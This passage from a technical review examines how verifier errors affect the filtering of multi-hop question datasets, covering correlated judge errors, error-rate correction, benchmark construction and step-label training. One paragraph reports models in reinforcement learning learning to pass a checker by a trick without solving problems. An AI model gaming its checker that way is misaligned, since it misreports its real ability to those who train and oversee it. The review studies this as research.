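Errors within a chain often share a cause. A verifier that confuses two people with the same name may do so at every hop that mentions them. Suppose a verifier accepts every bad hop in one chain in ten and catches every bad hop in the others. Its average false acceptance rate is still 10%. With 30% bad hops and ten-hop chains, the filter keeps 8.5% of the chains, compared with 2.6% when errors are independent, but only 19.8% of the kept chains are sound, compared with 64.3%. With independent errors, a chain with three bad hops passes only if the verifier makes three separate mistakes, whereas here a single shared cause can let all three through. The effect is much smaller with 5% bad hops (93.3% sound instead of 94.6%), because most flawed chains then have only one bad hop.

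A filter can also benefit when a verifier's errors cluster in the same chains. The medical verifier trained by Zheng and colleagues rejected 4.8% of the good steps in chains that contained errors. At that rate, about a third of the error-free chains, which averaged 8.4 steps, would have contained at least one false rejection, but only 2.0% did. Most false rejections evidently fell in chains that the filter should have discarded anyway, perhaps because good steps look suspicious after a bad one. For that verifier, the formula greatly overstates the loss of error-free chains.

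A common way to reduce errors is to take a vote among several models, which works well only if they make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main task was to judge entailment between two sentences, which is close to checking a hop against a sentence of evidence. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 items, and their majority label counted as the correct answer.

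Kohli converted the correlation between the models' errors into an effective number of votes, using a formula from survey sampling:

n<sub>eff</sub> = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. With φ = 0.391, nine judges give 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 effective votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

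All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with roughly 0.02% if their errors had been independent. The panel of nine was right on 72.0% of the items, and its best member on 71.8%. On two similar tasks, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points, but identifying the best member requires items with known answers.

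Some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagreed. But ambiguity cannot explain all of them, because the nine models still had only 2.67 effective votes on items where at least 80% of the people gave the same label. Asking the models to reason before answering slightly lowered the main figure, from 2.18 effective votes to 1.94.

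Newer models still make correlated errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses. They were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so their three votes amounted to only 1.41 effective votes. Errors were about as correlated between models from different companies as between models from the same company.

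Adding five small open models to a panel of six leading ones roughly doubled the effective number of votes, from 1.88 to 3.83, because the two groups made different mistakes. The mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, slightly more often than the six alone (90.0%) but less often than a trio of GPT, Claude and Grok (93.3%). More independent votes are therefore not always worth having if they come from weaker judges. Hossain and colleagues also caution that the effective number of votes measures how much information the votes carry and does not predict the majority's accuracy.

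A second verifier improves a chain filter less when its errors are correlated with the first verifier's. If two verifiers each accept 95% of good hops and 10% of bad ones, and a hop must pass both, the probability that both accept a bad hop is f² + φf(1 − f), where f is the 10% rate and φ is the correlation between their errors. This probability is 1% if the errors are independent and 4.5% if φ is 0.391. In the ten-hop example with 30% bad hops, the second verifier would raise the share of sound chains from 64.3% to 95.4% under independence, but only to 81.2% with that correlation. Neither study measured correlation on the hops of a chain, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

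### Stronger generators make errors that are harder to reject

A verifier's error rates also depend on the model that writes the chains. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models both solve problems and judge solutions without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions written by Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those written by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. To make the comparison fair, Zhou and colleagues used only problems that every solver got wrong at least once.

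The weaker models' mistakes were more often obvious ones, such as contradictions between steps. A strong model that makes an early mistake tends to reason consistently from it, so its solution reads like a correct one. Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern with nearly all verifiers on general-knowledge and language-reasoning questions. A better verifier did not reliably help, since GPT-4o gave little more benefit than the far smaller Qwen2.5-7B on solutions by strong models.

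Suppose the verifier accepts 95% of correct solutions from both solvers. If the weak solver is right half the time, filtering raises the share of correct solutions to 75%. If the strong solver is right 90% of the time, filtering raises the share only to 91%, so the strong solver still gives the better set, but the verifier barely improves it.

These verdicts are on whole solutions with a right or wrong final answer, so 0.17 is not a rate for single hops. Showing the verifier one hop and its evidence might help, because it would no longer be judging the coherence of the whole argument. But a strong model's mistakes in a factual chain may also be subtle, such as choosing someone who has the right name and fits the question but is the wrong person.

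Verifiers rejected correct solutions more often when the problem was harder. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of verifier errors, reports from the same experiments that verifiers rejected 49.0% of correct solutions to the hardest quarter of problems, but 0.6% for the easiest. Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare answers, so they can misjudge a solution when their own is wrong. A filter with this weakness discards many of the hard items a dataset builder most wants to keep.

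### Measuring and correcting the error rates

Published rates may not apply to a new set of chains, so a builder needs to measure them on a sample of that set. Suppose a verifier checks 100,000 hops and rejects 9,250 (9.25%). Reviewers then judge 2,000 randomly drawn hops without seeing the verifier's verdicts.

| | Reviewers say good | Reviewers say bad |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier accepts | 1,805 | 10 |
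| Verifier rejects | 95 | 90 |

The verifier accepted 10 of the 100 bad hops, so f = 10%. It rejected 95 of the 1,900 good ones, so its rate of false rejection, u = 1 − t, is 5%. The share of hops it rejects, r, includes bad hops that it caught and good ones that it rejected by mistake:

r = b(1 − f) + (1 − b)u

Solving for b gives the Rogan–Gladen formula, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

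b = (r − u) / (1 − u − f)

Here b = (0.0925 − 0.05)/0.85 = 0.05, so 5% of the hops are bad. The verifier rejected 9.25% of the hops, and about half of those rejections were mistakes.

The audit alone would have given the same estimate, since 100 of its 2,000 hops were bad. The formula is more useful when the same solver answers another batch of similar questions, because reviewers do not need to repeat the audit. If the verifier rejects 22% of the hops in that batch, the corrected share of bad hops is (0.22 − 0.05)/0.85, or 20%.

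Rates from a small audit are imprecise, especially the false acceptance rate f, which here is based on only ten accepted bad hops. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 5.5% to 17.4%. If 5% of hops are bad, the compounding formula then puts the share of sound chains at ten hops between 91% and 97%.

The sample also has to be random, or the builder has to correct for how it was drawn. If reviewers judged 2,000 accepted and 2,000 rejected hops from the first batch, they would find about 11 bad hops among the accepted and 973 among the rejected. Dividing 11 by 984 would wrongly imply that the verifier accepts only 1.1% of bad hops, because the accepted sample was drawn from 90,750 hops and the rejected sample from only 9,250. Scaled up to those totals, the counts are about 500 and 4,500, which gives the correct rate of 10%.

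The correction works poorly for a weak verifier. The denominator, 1 − u − f, which Gupta and Joshi call the verifier's Youden index, measures how well the verifier separates good hops from bad ones. It is 0.85 in the example but only 0.225 for the medical verifier on PRMBench. With that verifier, an error of one percentage point in the measured rejection rate would shift the estimate by more than four points. When the denominator is zero, the verdicts give no information about how many hops are bad.

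A verifier's old error rates can be badly misleading after a change of solver. Suppose a builder measured the verifier on Llama's solutions, accepting 32% of the wrong ones, and then switched to Qwen3-32B, whose wrong solutions the verifier accepts 83% of the time. If 20% of the new solutions are wrong and the verifier rejects 5% of correct ones, it will reject 7.4% overall. Using the old rates in the formula, the builder would calculate (0.074 − 0.05)/0.63 and conclude that only 3.8% of the solutions are wrong. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the trained model's own outputs, at the start and end of training.

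Reviewers can also judge whole chains, which avoids assuming that errors are independent. If they examine a random sample of 300 chains that the filter kept and find 279 fully sound, an estimated 93% of the kept chains are sound, with a 95% confidence interval of about 90–95%. Judging a sample of the rejected chains would show how many sound ones the filter had discarded.

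## Building datasets in which every hop is needed

Builders of multi-hop datasets can run the checks described so far before they release a question, then discard or rewrite the questions that fail. The film question would go through such a pipeline as follows:

1. **Choose linked facts.** A program finds that e1 and e2 both mention Lind, and that e2 and e3 both mention Turku.
2. **Compose the question.** A person or a language model joins the facts and leaves out the linking names: "In which country was the director of the film born?"
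3. **Test memory.** A solver gets the question alone. If it answers "Finland", the builder discards the question.
4. **Test sufficiency.** The solver gets all three sentences and has to answer "Finland".
5. **Test each hop.** The solver gets the evidence three more times, with a different sentence missing each time, and has to fail every time.
6. **Review.** A person reads the question with its evidence and accepts or rejects it.

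The film question would fail the fifth step, because almost any solver can locate Turku without e3. The builder could ask for the city instead, which leaves two hops, or replace Turku with an invented town.

### MuSiQue: joining single-hop questions

*MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) builds multi-hop questions by combining single-hop questions from five existing datasets. For example, it combines "Who was the first President of Namibia?" and "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" into "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?"

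They use a simple model to explain why such questions encourage shortcuts. Suppose a solver gets each hop right with probability p, and can answer the last sub-question with probability r even without the answers to the earlier ones. Working through all k hops succeeds with probability at most p<sup>k</sup>, while r doesn't depend on the length of the chain. If p = 0.8 and k = 4, working through every hop succeeds at most 41% of the time, so the shortcut is better whenever r is above 41%.

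Their condition for a good question is meant to keep r low. Let q<sub>i</sub> be a sub-question, a<sub>i</sub> its answer, C the paragraphs supplied, and M a strong trained solver. Then

M(q<sub>i</sub> with a<sub>j</sub> hidden; C) ≠ a<sub>i</sub>, whenever q<sub>i</sub> depends on the answer to q<sub>j</sub>

M(q<sub>i</sub>; no paragraphs) ≠ a<sub>i</sub>, for every sub-question

Unlike leave-one-out, the first line keeps all the evidence and removes only the linking name from the sub-question. In the film example, the solver gets the paragraphs and the question "Where was ___ born?" If only one paragraph mentions a birthplace, the solver will answer "Turku" without knowing who directed the film, and the question fails.

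Trivedi and colleagues first removed faulty single-hop questions, because even a small share of faults compounds when questions are joined. They dropped any question that none of five trained models could answer even partly correctly. They then looked for pairs in which the first answer is a named entity that the second question mentions, and used three automatic tests to check that both mentions refer to the same entity.

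Two copies of Longformer, a language model for long texts, then tested each pair of questions. They answered the first question without any paragraph, and the question passed if their average F1 was below 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. They answered the second question with the linking name hidden and its gold paragraph mixed with nine distractors. This question passed if the average F1 was at most 0.25, or at most 0.75 if the models did not pick out the gold paragraph perfectly. The pass rate was 74.5% for first questions but only 26.5% for second questions, so most second questions were answerable without the name meant to connect them to the first.

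Seventeen crowd workers wrote 24,814 questions of two to four hops from the surviving combinations, at a cost of about $11,000. They rejected 8% of the links because the two mentions referred to different things.

To measure the filter's effect, Trivedi and colleagues built a version of the dataset without it. A model limited to one paragraph scored 59.2 F1 on that version and 32.0 on the real one. A model with access to everything scored 60.6 and 42.3. A language model wrote the questions for the unfiltered version, so differences in wording may account for part of the gap. Keeping sub-questions, answers and paragraphs from appearing in both the training and test sets made an even larger difference. With an ordinary random split, the one-paragraph model scored 85.1, and a model not given the question scored 69.5.

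The filter used language models of the same general design as the solvers in the main tests, so it might simply have selected questions that confuse such models. Trivedi and colleagues checked this with an older kind of neural network, which scored only 13.6 F1. People also scored somewhat lower on MuSiQue than on HotpotQA, with 78.0 F1 compared with 84.5.

When they repeated the filtering on the finished validation set with newly trained models, 87.7% of the first questions and 79.0% of the second passed. About a fifth of the second questions failed a test they had passed before. Some had probably passed by luck the first time, and the new models may also have learned cues the old ones missed.

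The guarantee is weaker still for current models. Tao and colleagues found in their audit that three recent solvers needed only about a quarter of the hops in the MuSiQue questions they answered correctly. One reason may be that Trivedi and colleagues, to keep the procedure simple, applied the memory test only to the first question of each pair. In a longer chain, each middle question is also the first question of the next pair, so only the last hop can go untested. A solver that can answer from memory who succeeded Sam Nujoma doesn't need the last paragraph. The condition also depends on M, and current solvers can answer far more from memory than Longformer could.

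### WebDetective: leaving out one sentence at a time

*Demystifying Deep Search* (2025) describes WebDetective, a benchmark for agents that search Wikipedia. Its questions don't hint at the hops, so the agent has to find a chain of them itself. For example, one question is "Who is the father of Kane Cornes?" rather than "Who is the husband of the stepmother of the brother of Kane Cornes?", which lists the hops in order.

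Construction starts from a simple question whose answer has a direct link from the first page. A program blocks that link and searches for the shortest other path through Wikipedia's hyperlinks. From each page on the path it takes the sentence that contains the link to the next page. Let q be the question, v<sub>n</sub> the answer and E = {e<sub>1</sub>, …, e<sub>n</sub>} the sentences. A language model, LM, then runs three checks:

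- **Not in memory:** LM(q) ≠ v<sub>n</sub>
- **Sufficient:** LM(q, E) = v<sub>n</sub>
- **Every sentence needed:** LM(q, E − {e<sub>i</sub>}) ≠ v<sub>n</sub> for every i

Qwen3-235B alone ran all the checks. The third tests whether the chain is minimal for that model, which is a weaker property than being the only route through the documents. In the film example, {e1, e2, e3} could pass even if another page contained e4, because the test would not give e4 to the solver.

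WebDetective deals with other routes by restricting what the agent can find. In its copy of Wikipedia, a masking program hides the names of the entities along the path, and the agent can discover each one only by visiting the page before it. The agent therefore can't search for Chad Cornes, Kane's brother, before opening Kane's page.

The masking leaves some alternative routes open. One question asks which compilation album contains the song "Loneliness of a Middle Distance Runner". The intended path goes from a novel to the single that carried the song, then to the album. An agent can also go from the novel to the band, Belle and Sebastian, and find the album in its discography. The scoring accepts such routes, which is fair to the agent, but the single's page is therefore not necessary.

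Two researchers then reviewed about 450 questions that had passed all the automatic checks, and accepted 200 of them (44%). *Demystifying Deep Search* gives these common reasons for rejection:

- The chain of evidence did not address the question.
- A logical connection in the chain was missing.
- The wording hinted at the route, for example by mentioning an attribute that identifies a linking entity.

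The first two are failures of sufficiency, which the second check was supposed to catch. They can pass it because the model only has to name the right answer. The last sentence of a chain contains that name, so the model may guess it even if the chain goes through universities and colleagues while the question is about a family. If the guess changes whenever a sentence is removed, the chain also passes the third check.

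A question with a hint may still need every hop, so probably more than 44% of the 450 questions would suit a less demanding dataset. The review was also quick, taking about 20 hours, or two to three minutes per question, which is enough time for roughly one reading of each.

Even the example about Kane Cornes depends on unstated assumptions. Its evidence is that Kane's brother is Chad, Chad's stepmother is Nicole, and Nicole's husband is Graham. Graham is Kane's father only if the brothers have the same father and Nicole has not remarried. Most readers would assume both, but a strict verifier would reject the last step.

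### How a leave-one-out filter selects faulty questions

A leave-one-out filter counts a hop as necessary if a solver fails without it. The solver can fail for other reasons, so the filter can also keep questions that don't need that hop.

Suppose a solver fails at random 10% of the time, even when it has all the evidence it needs. A three-hop question that needs every hop passes 90% of the time, because the solver only has to succeed once, with the full evidence. A question with one unnecessary hop should be rejected, but it passes 9% of the time (0.9 × 0.1), when the solver succeeds with the full evidence and then fails at random without that hop.

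Repeating the runs makes such accidents rare. A stricter filter might run every condition three times and require at least two correct answers with the full evidence and no correct answers after any deletion. The table compares the two filters on several kinds of question and omits the memory test.

| Three-hop question | Right with full evidence | Right after a deletion | Passes with one run each | Passes with three runs each |
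|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every hop is needed | 90% | never | 90% | 97.2% |
| One hop is not needed | 90% | 90% without that hop, otherwise never | 9% | 0.1% |
| Two answers fit, and the solver picks one at random | 50% | 50% | 6.3% | 0.1% |
| The key is wrong, and the solver makes the same mistake | 90% | never | 90% | 97.2% |
| The context has a second route that is too hard for this solver | 90% | never | 90% | 97.2% |

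Repetition almost eliminates the faults in the second and third rows, but it cannot remove those in the last two, because there the solver fails for the same reason every time. The key would be wrong, for example, if e2 were about a different Lind, much as Kwon and colleagues found two Lorenzo Costas confused. A solver that makes the same mistake as the builder will answer "Finland" when given all three sentences and fail to do so when any one is missing, so the question passes every test even though its evidence doesn't establish the answer.

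For the last row, suppose we replace e4 with a sentence that gives the same information indirectly, such as a remark that Lind was born in the same country as the composer Sibelius. A weak solver may miss the connection where a stronger one might catch it. The filter would then record the hop as necessary, even though it is necessary only for the weak solver.

These faults also make up a larger share of the remaining candidates as the filter removes others. For example, 1,000 candidates might include 100 that need every hop, 850 with one unnecessary hop, and 50 with a wrong key that also misleads the solver.

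| | Candidates | Kept with one run each | Kept with three runs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every hop needed | 100 | 90 | 97 |
| One unnecessary hop | 850 | 77 | 1 |
| Wrong key, shared mistake | 50 | 45 | 49 |
| Share of kept questions that are good | 10% | 43% | 66% |

In this invented example, questions with a wrong answer key make up 5% of the candidates but 33% of those the stricter filter keeps. In general, the fewer good questions there are among the candidates, the larger the share of kept questions that are faulty and only appear to need every hop. WebDetective probably had few good candidates, since most paths between two Wikipedia pages have nothing to do with the question. That may help explain why its reviewers rejected more than half of the questions that passed the automatic checks.

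A second solver helps if it makes different mistakes, and a stronger one is more likely to find routes that the first one missed. The control run described earlier, which removes only background text, identifies questions on which the solver fails after any deletion. The builder can also test for a success instead of a failure, for example by changing Lind's birthplace to Bergen, adding that Bergen is in Norway, and checking that the answer becomes "Norway". These checks won't reliably catch a mistake that every solver shares with the builder, so someone also has to read the evidence.

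### Filtering benchmarks that already exist

SAFE checks steps as a model writes them and also filters existing benchmarks. For the filter, Kwon and colleagues had a language model, gpt-oss-120b, turn the gold passages into triples, with up to two more rounds to add any it had missed. The model then looked for a path of triples from the question to the answer. If it found none, they flagged the question as unverifiable.

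| Dataset | Training questions flagged | Validation questions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 2.6% | 3.1% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 4.5% | 7.2% |
| MuSiQue | 10.8% | 14.2% |

Some of the flagged questions are certainly faulty. One asks for the nationality of a director the passage calls Palestinian, but the answer key has "Lebanon". Another asks where a film composer died, but the passages give only the year. A third asks about an Oscar won by Lauren Bacall's spouse, but no passage mentions that Bacall was married to Humphrey Bogart.

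Other flagged questions are sound, such as the one about the judge on *Dancing with the Stars*, for which the extraction failed to produce a complete path. The percentages therefore measure how often the program found no complete path, not how many questions are flawed.

Longer chains give the extraction more chances to miss something, but a rough calculation suggests that this explains only part of MuSiQue's high rate. If every flag on HotpotQA's two-hop validation questions came from a missed hop, the program would miss about 1.6% of hops. At that rate it would flag about 4% of MuSiQue's validation questions, given their mix of two, three and four hops, but it flagged 14.2%. Either MuSiQue has more faulty questions or its passages state the facts less directly.

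An example that You, Yu and Zhang take from MuSiQue fits both explanations. The question asks for the spouse of the musician who made the album *Green*, but the supporting paragraph calls that musician the "partner" of the woman in the answer key. A strict verifier would reject the step from "partner" to "spouse", though many readers would accept it.

Kwon and colleagues also tested whether training on flagged questions makes a verifier worse. They trained one verifier on their usual 11,500 examples and another on the same examples plus 5,300 flagged ones. Five solvers averaged 85.6% accuracy with the first verifier and 83.0% with the second. Every solver did worse with the second, by 1.8 to 3.3 points, and the average loss was largest on MuSiQue.

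They conclude that the flagged examples taught the verifier to approve unsupported steps. But the test may exaggerate the benefit of filtering, because its questions had passed the same filter. Every test question therefore had an extractable path, which favors a verifier trained only on such questions. Testing both verifiers on unfiltered questions with corrected answer keys would show how much of the loss remains. Adding 5,300 unflagged examples instead of the flagged ones would show whether training set size matters.

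The filter also doesn't test whether hops are necessary, since a question can have both a complete path and a shortcut.

### Yield and human effort

Two benchmarks from 2026 divide the work between programs and people differently. *Omanic* (Gu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) extends two-hop MuSiQue questions to four hops. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the additional sub-questions from facts in Wikidata, a public database of triples, and at least one hop in each question had to involve mathematics.

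Their automatic filter tests difficulty by having four small models try each question and discarding those that two or more models answer correctly. This removed 3,415 questions and left 10,296 (75%) for training. A question can survive because it needs all four hops, because one hop is hard, or because the answer key is wrong.

A question can even survive the filter because the models guessed wrong. The filter removed 25% of the questions. If the models chose among four options, as in the paper's main test, random guessing by all four would have removed 26%. Qwen3-8B, one of the four, scored 25.7% on the finished multiple-choice test, where chance is 25%. The filter may therefore have been close to random, although the similar percentages could be a coincidence.

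One of the published examples has a shortcut that the filter did not catch. The question is which political party in the home country of the author of *Candida* was founded a certain number of years before 1968. That number is 35, the number of committees of three that can be formed from seven people, and calculating it is a hop that relies on no document. The intended route goes through Bernard Shaw to Ireland, but all four options are Irish parties, so a solver only needs to know which one was founded in 1933.

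For the test set, ten annotators spent about 300 hours on 1,172 candidates and kept 967 (83%). They checked each fact against Wikipedia, worked through the calculations, and corrected mistakes where they could. They also tried to reach the answer without the intermediate hops. The questions averaged 4.18 on a five-point scale for how well a question hides its answer, where 4 means that background details might help a model narrow down the options.

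*AgenticRAGTracer* (You, Yu and Zhang, 2026) tests each hop. Its pipeline, which uses GPT-4o-mini by default, adds one fact at a time and retests the question after each addition. A question passes only if the solver fails without documents, succeeds with all of them, and fails when any one is missing. Other automatic checks remove questions that reveal a linking entity or confuse two people with the same name.

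A dataset in which every hop is needed must exclude questions with inflated hop counts. One such question in HotpotQA asks who became White House chief of staff when Elaine Duke became acting Secretary of Homeland Security. It is supposed to need two documents, but the one about Duke already gives the answer, John F. Kelly. A leave-one-out test, which removes one document at a time, would catch this because the question can still be answered without Kelly's page.

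The method did not catch every question that can be answered with a hop missing. One of their three-hop examples asks which spacecraft measured the distance to the hotter of two stars, Omega Persei and HD 195564. Without the page on Omega Persei, a solver can't compare the temperatures, but the page on HD 195564 mentions the spacecraft, Hipparcos, so most solvers would probably still give that answer. The question may have passed because GPT-4o-mini declined to answer, which the filter would count as a failure.

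Three annotators judged each finished question and settled disagreements by discussing them with the authors. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.65, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Of the 1,305 questions in the benchmark, 864 have two hops, 293 have three and 148 have four.

| Benchmark | Hops | Automatic test of the hops | Human work | Final size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 2–4 | hides the linking name | 17 crowd workers wrote the questions | 24,814 |
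| WebDetective | mostly 2 or 3 | leave-one-out | 2 reviewers, about 20 hours | 200 of about 450 reviewed |
| Omanic, test set | 4 | difficulty only | 10 annotators, about 300 hours | 967 of 1,172 reviewed |
| AgenticRAGTracer | 2–4 | leave-one-out | 3 annotators per question | 1,305 |

Omanic's higher acceptance rate (83%, against 44% for WebDetective) does not show that it had better candidates, because the two datasets were reviewed differently. Omanic's annotators spent about 15 minutes on each candidate and could repair it, while WebDetective's reviewers spent two or three minutes and could only accept or reject it. WebDetective also rejected questions for giving hints, whereas Omanic's questions spell out the route to the answer.

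Multiple-choice options can let a solver skip a hop, but they can also be designed to show that it did. *AgentHop* (2026) describes 1,011 questions left after four stages of generation and four of filtering and auditing. The questions are about scientific papers that cite one another, and each has one wrong option taken from the paper where the search starts. An agent that never follows a citation will find support for that option, so choosing it indicates that the agent stopped at the first paper. In the Omanic example, an option naming a party from another country would have exposed a solver that skipped Shaw.

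### Training questions for search agents

Developers who train search agents need many more questions than people can review, so they rely more on how a program constructs each question. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes a pipeline that follows links between Wikipedia articles towards better-known ones, then writes the question in reverse, from the well-known article back to a hidden answer. The question refers to every entity in between only by its relation to the previous one, so an agent has to resolve them in order.

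If several entities fit the description, the pipeline adds attributes that are each too general to identify the intended answer but that only it has in combination. This reduces ambiguity, which a necessity filter can miss. The pipeline also measures the difficulty of each candidate question and sets a minimum and maximum. The maximum is useful because a question that no solver can answer may have a wrong answer key.

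*Iris* (2026) describes a similar method for removing shortcuts. A model writes a question from a graph of linked entities, then replaces every searchable name with a description so that an agent can't skip to the middle of the chain by searching for a name. But each description must still identify a single entity, and an agent can also search for a very specific description.

Other pipelines are meant to produce questions in which every hop is necessary, but they test a different property. For *SagaQA* (2026), a benchmark about television series, a language model judges whether each question needs at least two pieces of information. The model is given the question without the source material, so it can detect that a question has two parts but not whether one scene answers both. The hand check of HotpotQA had the same weakness.

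*BOUND* (2026) rejects generated questions that have fewer than two distinct conditions or that contain the answer, then checks once that the evidence supports each remaining question. A question with two conditions can pass both checks even if one condition alone identifies the answer, like the HotpotQA question about the founder of a company that had only one founder. *TRACE* (2026) sets the stricter goal that each question should need at least two irreplaceable documents. For every starting document, its pipeline generates several candidates, rejects some, and keeps the one with the highest score. Whether the documents are irreplaceable depends on what the score measures, and choosing the highest-scoring candidate also favours any fault that raises the score.

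*HyperEyes* (2026), which trains agents to search with both images and text, relies on a solver's failure on a much larger scale. It discards every question that one large model, Qwen3-VL-235B, can answer without tools, and calls the remaining 271,000 "genuinely tool-dependent". But this filter keeps almost every question with a wrong answer key, because the model is unlikely to give the same wrong answer. If 5% of the candidates have a wrong key and the model answers 40% of the others from memory, the share with a wrong key rises from 5% to 8%. A sufficiency test would remove most of the questions with wrong keys.

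Human checks of such training data are rarer, but *MTA-Agent* (2026) reports one. Its pipeline produced about 21,000 training examples that combine an image with a search, at an average cost of $0.28 each. Three annotators per chain checked 444 chains and found that 89.4% of single-hop answers were correct. If the errors are independent, the compounding rule implies that about 80% of two-hop chains and 64% of four-hop chains are fully correct.

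They also found that 76.3% of the questions required the image, so the hop that reads the image was unnecessary in almost a quarter of them. The developers kept these questions because they still give an agent practice in searching and reasoning.

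## What verifier errors do to models trained on filtered data

A verifier's mistakes can spread from a dataset to the models trained on it in three ways. A model can learn to imitate the chains that the verifier accepted. The verifier's verdicts can also serve as labels for training a new step verifier, or as rewards in reinforcement learning, where a model writes its own chains and training makes the rewarded ones more likely.

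Two mistakes on the film question show the differences. Suppose that, according to the passage, Lind was born in Turku and later lived in Helsinki. A model writes "Lind was born in Helsinki", and the verifier accepts the step because the passage connects the two names. The final answer, "Finland", is still correct. In another chain, the verifier rejects the true hop "Turku is in Finland" because the passage only calls Turku a port on Finland's south-west coast. A single mistake changes little, but a verifier that makes it regularly could have these effects:

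| Route | Accepts "Lind was born in Helsinki" | Rejects "Turku is in Finland" |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | the model learns to treat a home as a birthplace | the whole chain disappears, including its good hops |
| Training a step verifier | the new verifier learns to accept the same confusion | the new verifier learns to reject facts stated indirectly |
| Reinforcement learning | the model makes the confusion more often, and earns more reward for it | the model learns to avoid the hop, or to word it in a way that passes |

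### Imitating accepted chains

False rejections change the mix of examples that a model trains on. Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers reject far more correct solutions to hard problems than to easy ones. At the rates they measured, a dataset that started with equal numbers of correct solutions to hard and easy problems would end up with about half as many hard examples as easy ones. The model cannot make up for this during training because the discarded chains are not in its training data.

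Even rare false acceptances may matter later. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which six models first imitated another model's solutions, 1.2% of which had passed the checker by a trick without solving the problem. During later reinforcement learning, two of the six began to use the trick within 100 steps, and their real performance collapsed. Two of eight models trained without the imitation stage also discovered the trick, but their performance stopped improving rather than collapsing. These numbers are too small to show that imitation made the trick more common, though it may have made the damage worse. Removing the solutions that used the trick from the training data prevented the models from inheriting it.

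### Step labels estimated from rollouts

Training a step verifier takes a large number of labelled steps, and people are slow and expensive annotators. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, proposed an automatic method that became widely used. They cut a solution after the step in question, have a model complete it N times, and compare the answers with the key. These completions are called rollouts. They give two kinds of label:

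hard label = 1 if at least one of the N answers is correct, and 0 otherwise

soft label = the share of the N answers that are correct

The labels measure whether a step can still lead to the right answer, not whether the step is correct. If a rollout succeeds with probability q, the step gets a hard label of 1 with probability 1 − (1 − q)<sup>N</sup>. With eight rollouts and q = 10%, that is 57%, both for a false step from which the model recovers one time in ten and for a true step in a problem so hard that the model rarely finishes it. "Lind was born in Helsinki" would get 1 for both labels, because every rollout can reach "Finland" without correcting the step. A step stating the film's release year would also get 1 for both.

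*Math-Shepherd* acknowledges that its definition adds noise, but the labels were still useful. On the grade-school problems in GSM8K, a 7-billion-parameter model improved its accuracy from 77.9% to 79.0% by imitating its own correct solutions, and to 84.1% through reinforcement learning with a step verifier trained on rollout labels.

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from Alibaba's Qwen team, compared three sources of labels. The team trained two verifiers on the same 860,000 solutions, one with rollout labels and the other with the verdicts of a 72-billion-parameter language model, and trained a third on an existing set of human labels. They tested all three on ProcessBench, where a verifier has to find the first wrong step in a solution or confirm that there is none. The ProcessBench F1 score combines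 accuracy on flawed and on sound solutions. In a second test, each verifier picked one of eight solutions and was scored only on whether the final answer was correct.

| Source of labels | Solutions | F1, grade-school problems | F1, hardest problems | F1, average of four sets | Right answer when picking one of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Language model | 860,000 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
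| People | 264,000 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Human labels gave the best error detection with less than a third of the data, although Gupta and Joshi report that about 20% of the labels in that set are wrong. The ranking reversed when only the final answer counted. The differences on that measure are small, and a majority vote over the eight answers scored 66.2%, higher than all three verifiers. Still, we would expect a reversal if rollout labels teach a verifier to predict the answer instead of checking the steps.

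A more direct test used solutions that reach the right answer despite a wrong step, as in the Helsinki example. A verifier trained on the original *Math-Shepherd* labels found the error in 3.8% of these solutions, while one trained on human labels found it in 38.2%.

False rejections also hurt training. Zhang and colleagues removed every step after the first one labelled wrong, so one mistaken label could discard several good steps. Results also got worse as they raised the number of successful rollouts required to call a step correct above one, which suggests that mislabelling good steps did more harm than letting some bad ones through.

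To fix this, they kept a solution only if the rollouts and the language model agreed on where the first error was. This left about 40% of the data, and a verifier trained on it did about as well as one trained on all the language model's verdicts. But this filter would not remove the Helsinki error if the language model also accepted it.

Researchers still use rollout labels. *SCAN* (2025) tries to reduce their noise, and *StepWiser* (2025) trains a verifier to reason before judging a step, but still takes its labels from final answers. The review *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) repeats the Qwen team's conclusion that automatic labels can be less reliable than human ones.

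### The factor J in reinforcement learning

In GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning for language models, the model answers each question several times. A verifier gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0. Training then makes an answer more likely if its reward is above the group's average and less likely if it is below. The difference between an answer's reward and the group's average is called the advantage.

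Let g be the share of answers that are good, f the false acceptance rate and u the false rejection rate. A good answer earns 1 − u on average and a bad one earns f. The gap between them is

J = 1 − f − u

This is the verifier's Youden index, mentioned earlier. The average reward in the group is g(1 − u) + (1 − g)f, which equals f + gJ. Subtracting it gives the expected advantages:

good answer: (1 − u) − (f + gJ) = J(1 − g)

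bad answer: f − (f + gJ) = −Jg

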